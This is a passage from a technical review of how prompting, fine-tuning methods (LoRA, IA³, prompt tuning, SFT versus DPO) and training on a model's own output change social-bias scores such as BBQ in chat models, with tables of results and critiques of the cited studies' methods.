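In DiscrimEval, a model makes yes-or-no decisions about people. The score is the average effect of age, gender and race on the log odds of a favourable answer, so 0.05 means a change of about 5% in the odds. After this training, all three models moved closer to the ideal of 50% on CrowS-Pairs, but their bias on disambiguated BBQ questions rose slightly.

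The BBQ and CrowS-Pairs scores changed little with the mix of opinions. DiscrimEval scores changed more, particularly when nearly all the answers came from one political party. Having the models reason before answering generally lowered BBQ bias but raised DiscrimEval scores.

### Adapting a chat model with a prompt

Prompting doesn't change a model's weights, so it can't overwrite what the model learned in post-training, but it also can't be relied on to remove bias. In the four instruction-tuned models that *Bias after Prompting* covers, occupation biases in prompted answers correlated at 0.94 or higher with those in the models' ordinary word predictions. On BBQ, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age but as low as 0.42 for nationality.

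A high correlation means the same occupations stay biased in the same directions, but the biases can still shrink. For Llama 3 70B, asking which person the pronoun referred to reduced the average bias from 22.0 points to 9.9.

Prompts meant to reduce bias had uneven results. On Llama 3 8B, an instruction to avoid bias lowered the bias score only from 27.8 to 25.8, and asking the model to reconsider its answers raised it slightly. A method that first replaces gendered words with neutral placeholders lowered the score to 5.7, with accuracy falling from 94.9% to 90.3%. But with the same method, the correlation with the original biases stayed at 0.95 on Mistral and 0.93 on Falcon. A developer who switches models would have to test the prompt again.

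### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Taraghi and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on fine-tuning chat models with data that nobody intended to be harmful. They used the chat versions of four models, all from 2024, with these BBQ scores before fine-tuning:

| Chat model | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
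| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.28 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

The researchers fine-tuned each model with LoRA, IA³, prompt tuning and P-tuning. IA³ learns vectors that rescale some of the model's internal signals, and P-tuning is a more elaborate version of prompt tuning. They took about 20,800 training examples from each of two popular collections of cleaned conversations, UltraChat and UltraFeedback.

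They also varied the number of epochs and the learning rate, and used either SFT or DPO (only SFT on Gemma, because DPO wouldn't run). Of the 264 resulting models, 10 produced invalid output and 19 had become much worse at conversation. The researchers tested the other 235 on BBQ-Lite, a shorter version of BBQ from which they had removed 200 faulty questions.

Fairness generally got worse. Accuracy on ambiguous questions, where "unknown" is the right answer, fell by at least 13 percentage points in a quarter of the results. On disambiguated questions, accuracy also fell and bias rose, but these effects were smaller. Bias on ambiguous questions did not change significantly overall.

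The method of fine-tuning mattered a lot. The following changes are averages over the four models after five epochs of SFT on UltraFeedback at the lower learning rate:

| Method | Accuracy, ambiguous | Accuracy, disambiguated | Bias, ambiguous | Bias, disambiguated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IA³ | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | −0.059 | +0.002 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | −0.060 | −0.081 | −0.018 | +0.026 |
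| Prompt tuning, 20 vectors | −0.094 | −0.125 | −0.040 | −0.001 |
| Prompt tuning, 100 vectors | −0.328 | −0.243 | −0.061 | +0.003 |
| P-tuning, 20 vectors | −0.216 | −0.096 | −0.002 | +0.021 |
| P-tuning, 100 vectors | −0.223 | −0.181 | −0.030 | +0.032 |

Across the main experiments, IA³ had no significant effect on any fairness score. LoRA significantly lowered only accuracy on ambiguous questions, while the two prompt-based methods lowered accuracy on both ambiguous and disambiguated questions. Taraghi and colleagues therefore recommend LoRA or IA³. But IA³ changed all four scores by an average of 0.000, which suggests that it hardly altered the models' BBQ answers at this learning rate. When the researchers applied IA³ to a different part of the attention mechanism, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by 0.085.

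Prompt tuning was the most successful method in Agarwal and colleagues' BERT experiments. In those experiments the learned vectors encoded the debiasing and stayed frozen, whereas here they encode the new task.

Qwen was the only model with no significant change in fairness. Llama, Mistral and Gemma all lost accuracy on both kinds of question, and in a quarter of Llama's results, accuracy on ambiguous questions fell by at least 30 points. Qwen is also the only one of the four whose documentation mentions debiasing as an aim of post-training. One model isn't enough to show that debiasing made Qwen more robust, but Qwen's stability doesn't fit the idea that stronger alignment fades faster.

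### SFT, DPO and the number of epochs

SFT reduced fairness more than DPO did. SFT significantly worsened three of the four fairness scores, while none differed significantly from the original model's after DPO. A higher learning rate also lowered accuracy on ambiguous questions and increased bias on disambiguated ones.

Liu and colleagues found a similar result for political opinions. A second round of SFT on balanced answers could remove a model's existing preference for one party, but DPO on balanced answers left most of it in place. But they used a learning rate 40 times higher for SFT than for DPO, which could explain much of the difference. Taraghi and colleagues matched the learning rates, so their comparison is more convincing.

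No fairness score differed significantly between models fine-tuned for one epoch and those fine-tuned for five. If every update overwrites some of the debiasing, five times as many updates should overwrite more of it. But this comparison has at most 16 matched pairs, one for each combination of model and method, and all of them used the lower learning rate, so the test could easily miss a moderate difference.

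The researchers also fine-tuned 96 models on CodeAlpaca, a collection of 20,000 programming tasks. This mostly reduced fairness too, by about as much as matched runs on conversations did. Programming tasks should contain few stereotypes, so this is close to the missing test of whether debiasing fades on task data free of social bias. The result suggests that fairness may decline even without stereotyped data. However, the researchers didn't measure bias in the programming data, and they had no base model with the same training for comparison.

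### Stereotypes or fewer "unknown" answers?

A drop in ambiguous accuracy means that the model answers "unknown" less often, not necessarily that its stereotypes have become stronger. Llama's original accuracy of 0.57 and bias score of 0.16 imply that it gave about 57 "unknown", 30 stereotyped and 13 counter-stereotyped answers per 100 ambiguous questions. If fine-tuning lowered its accuracy to 0.27 and left the bias score unchanged, it would give about 27 "unknown", 45 stereotyped and 28 counter-stereotyped answers.

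The number of stereotyped answers has risen by half, which could harm users. The model is now less likely to answer that it can't tell, but stereotyped answers make up a smaller share of its wrong answers, down from 69% to 61%.

Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, have results that could come from the same problem. They trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on a safety task and then on a capability task, or in the opposite order. Each dataset had 2,261 examples, and each stage of training lasted 100 updates. The safety tasks were BBQ, recognising toxic statements from the ToxiGen dataset, and responding well to criticism in SaFeRDialogues. These are the percentage points of safety accuracy that the model lost during capability training:

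| Capability task | ToxiGen | BBQ | SaFeRDialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 6.9 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.0 | 46.9 | 0.8 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no) | 38.1 | 13.5 | 4.4 |

Performance on the safety task fell by an average of 17.9 points when capability training came second. When safety training came second, capability accuracy fell by an average of only 3.8 points, and the safety task lost more in all nine pairs.

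BBQ accuracy fell from about 98% to 55% after fine-tuning on ARC and to 51% after fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA. Half the questions in the BBQ training set were ambiguous. If the same was true of the test set, a model that answered every disambiguated question correctly but never chose "unknown" would score 50%. Training on exam questions that always have a definite answer could teach a model to stop choosing "unknown" without teaching it any stereotypes. Reporting the number of "unknown" answers separately would show whether this happened.

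After the models lost their safety training, another round with 5% of the safety data, or about 113 examples, returned most of them almost to their original performance. This suggests that capability training had left much of the earlier learning in place. To confirm this, the researchers would need to know how well a Llama 2 model without the earlier safety training learns the same tasks from 113 examples.

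Ung and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why safety tasks fade faster. After the model had trained on BBQ and ToxiGen, small changes to its weights in some directions could sharply raise its loss on those tasks. How steeply the loss rose explained 85% of the variation in forgetting across the six tasks. This supports the overwriting explanation, but six tasks is a small sample, and the safety and capability tasks differ in many other ways.

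### Forgetting more about some groups than others

Average scores can hide larger losses for some groups. To measure this, Ung and colleagues define

forgetting for group g = accuracy on g before the second task − accuracy on g after it

biased forgetting for group g = forgetting for group g − average forgetting

The biased forgetting figures reported are usually the highest among the groups. After training on ToxiGen and then CommonsenseQA 2.0, average forgetting was 38.1 points and biased forgetting for statements about Muslims was 10.1 points, so the model lost about 48 points of accuracy on those statements. Statements about Muslims also had the largest loss after training on ARC and CommonsenseQA, with biased forgetting of 7.4 and 4.8 points. On BBQ, the highest biased forgetting was between 2.1 and 4.5 points, and questions about age and disability were always among the four worst of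 the nine categories.

The highest value is hard to interpret because it would usually be positive even if all groups were equally affected. With 100 test statements per group and average forgetting of 38%, each group's figure would have a standard error of nearly 5 points, so the worst of 13 groups would be about 8 points above the average by chance. The same group came out worst three times, which is stronger evidence that the groups differ, but if those tests used the same statements, a few unusual statements could be the cause.

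In the experiments by Taraghi and colleagues, sexual orientation and nationality were the most fragile categories, though they had been among the fairest before fine-tuning, along with race and ethnicity. A good score in the original model therefore doesn't show that a category will stay fair after fine-tuning. For age, accuracy fell on both kinds of question. Safety scores can't replace fairness tests either. In the table above, rank-16 LoRA lowered accuracy on both kinds of BBQ question, yet the models responded safely to harmful requests 7 percentage points more often.

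### Fairness can worsen while the loss improves

Developers often monitor fine-tuning by tracking loss or perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each next word. Lower is better for both. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) found in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* that perplexity can improve while a model becomes less fair.

They started with Qwen2.5 0.5B, a small base model, and trained it on 27,752 biographies with equal numbers from 28 professions. The model then completed biographies from their first 30 tokens and trained on the results. They repeated this for several rounds, each time using text from the latest model, and compared it with further training on the original human biographies. The gap below is the root mean square difference between men and women in correctly identified professions:

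| Training | Perplexity | Accuracy on MMLU (general knowledge) | Gap between men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round on human text | 16.07 | 42.1% | 13.2 |
| Four more rounds on human text | 12.01 | 34.6% | 12.6 |
| Four rounds on the model's own text | 11.47 | 33.8% | 20.4 |

Perplexity and general knowledge were almost the same after both kinds of repeated training, but the gap was much larger after training on the model's own text. A developer who checked only perplexity and general knowledge would have missed this difference.

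Most of the increase came from a few professions. When choosing between "attorney" and "paralegal", the model recognised male attorneys 21 percentage points more often than female ones after the first round on human text, and 49 points more often by the fifth round on its own text. For nurses, the gap in favour of women grew from 9 points to 43.

The evidence is mixed on whether fairness is an early warning sign of general decline, as Proskurina and colleagues describe it. When the model wrote whole biographies from three examples, the gap peaked at 18.8 in the second round but returned to 13.5 by the fifth, when MMLU accuracy had fallen to 25%, the level of random guessing. Perplexity improved, but they measured it on each round's own training text, and a model's own text is easier for it to predict, so the improvement doesn't show that the model got better at ordinary language.

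Perplexity is a poor measure of bias. Suppose one word in 100 involves a stereotype, and training halves the probability the model gives to the right word in those places. The average loss then rises by 0.01 × ln 2, or about 0.007, which raises a perplexity of 12.00 to 12.08. Normal variation during training would easily hide this increase. If the training data contain the stereotype, learning it lowers the loss.

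A developer who wants to notice such changes could run a fixed bias test on several saved checkpoints during training.

### Does more fine-tuning data make a chat model less fair?

None of the studies here varies the number of fine-tuning examples while measuring social bias in a chat model. Taraghi and colleagues kept their conversation samples at about 20,800, and Ung and colleagues used 2,261 examples per task. The training-size effect reported in 2021 therefore remains untested in the kind of model developers now use.

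*Bias after Prompting* gave Llama 3 8B between 20 and 100 solved examples in the prompt before each question. Going from 20 to 100 stereotyped examples raised its bias from 27.1 to 30.6 points, while the same increase in counter-stereotyped examples lowered it from 24.3 to 20.6. With a mixture, bias fell from 26.3 to 18.3, but accuracy also fell, from 96.7% to 83.1%. So more examples seem to move bias in the direction of their content, as expected if the model learns the bias from the data.

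Liu and colleagues varied the amount of ordinary task data, but they measured political opinions instead of social bias. They mixed 2,500 opinion examples with 2,500 to 12,500 general knowledge questions. The models still exaggerated whichever party's opinions were more common in the data, and adding more than 2,500 questions did not consistently reduce the exaggeration further. Because the models saw both kinds of data together, the experiment tests whether task data dilute what a model is learning, not whether later training erases it.

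They also gave base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same SFT on opinions, a comparison needed to test for fairness forgetting. Afterwards, the two versions' agreement with Democratic answers differed by only 0.02 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, so the earlier instruction tuning had almost no influence on the result. But this SFT trained the models directly on the opinions in question, so it doesn't show that training on an unrelated task would have the same effect.

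Researchers could test social bias in the same way by training a chat model and its base version on 1,000, 5,000, 20,000 and 200,000 UltraChat conversations. The collection has about 208,000 conversations, so this would need no new data. Base models often struggle to follow BBQ's answer format, but comparing the probabilities of the possible answers would avoid this.
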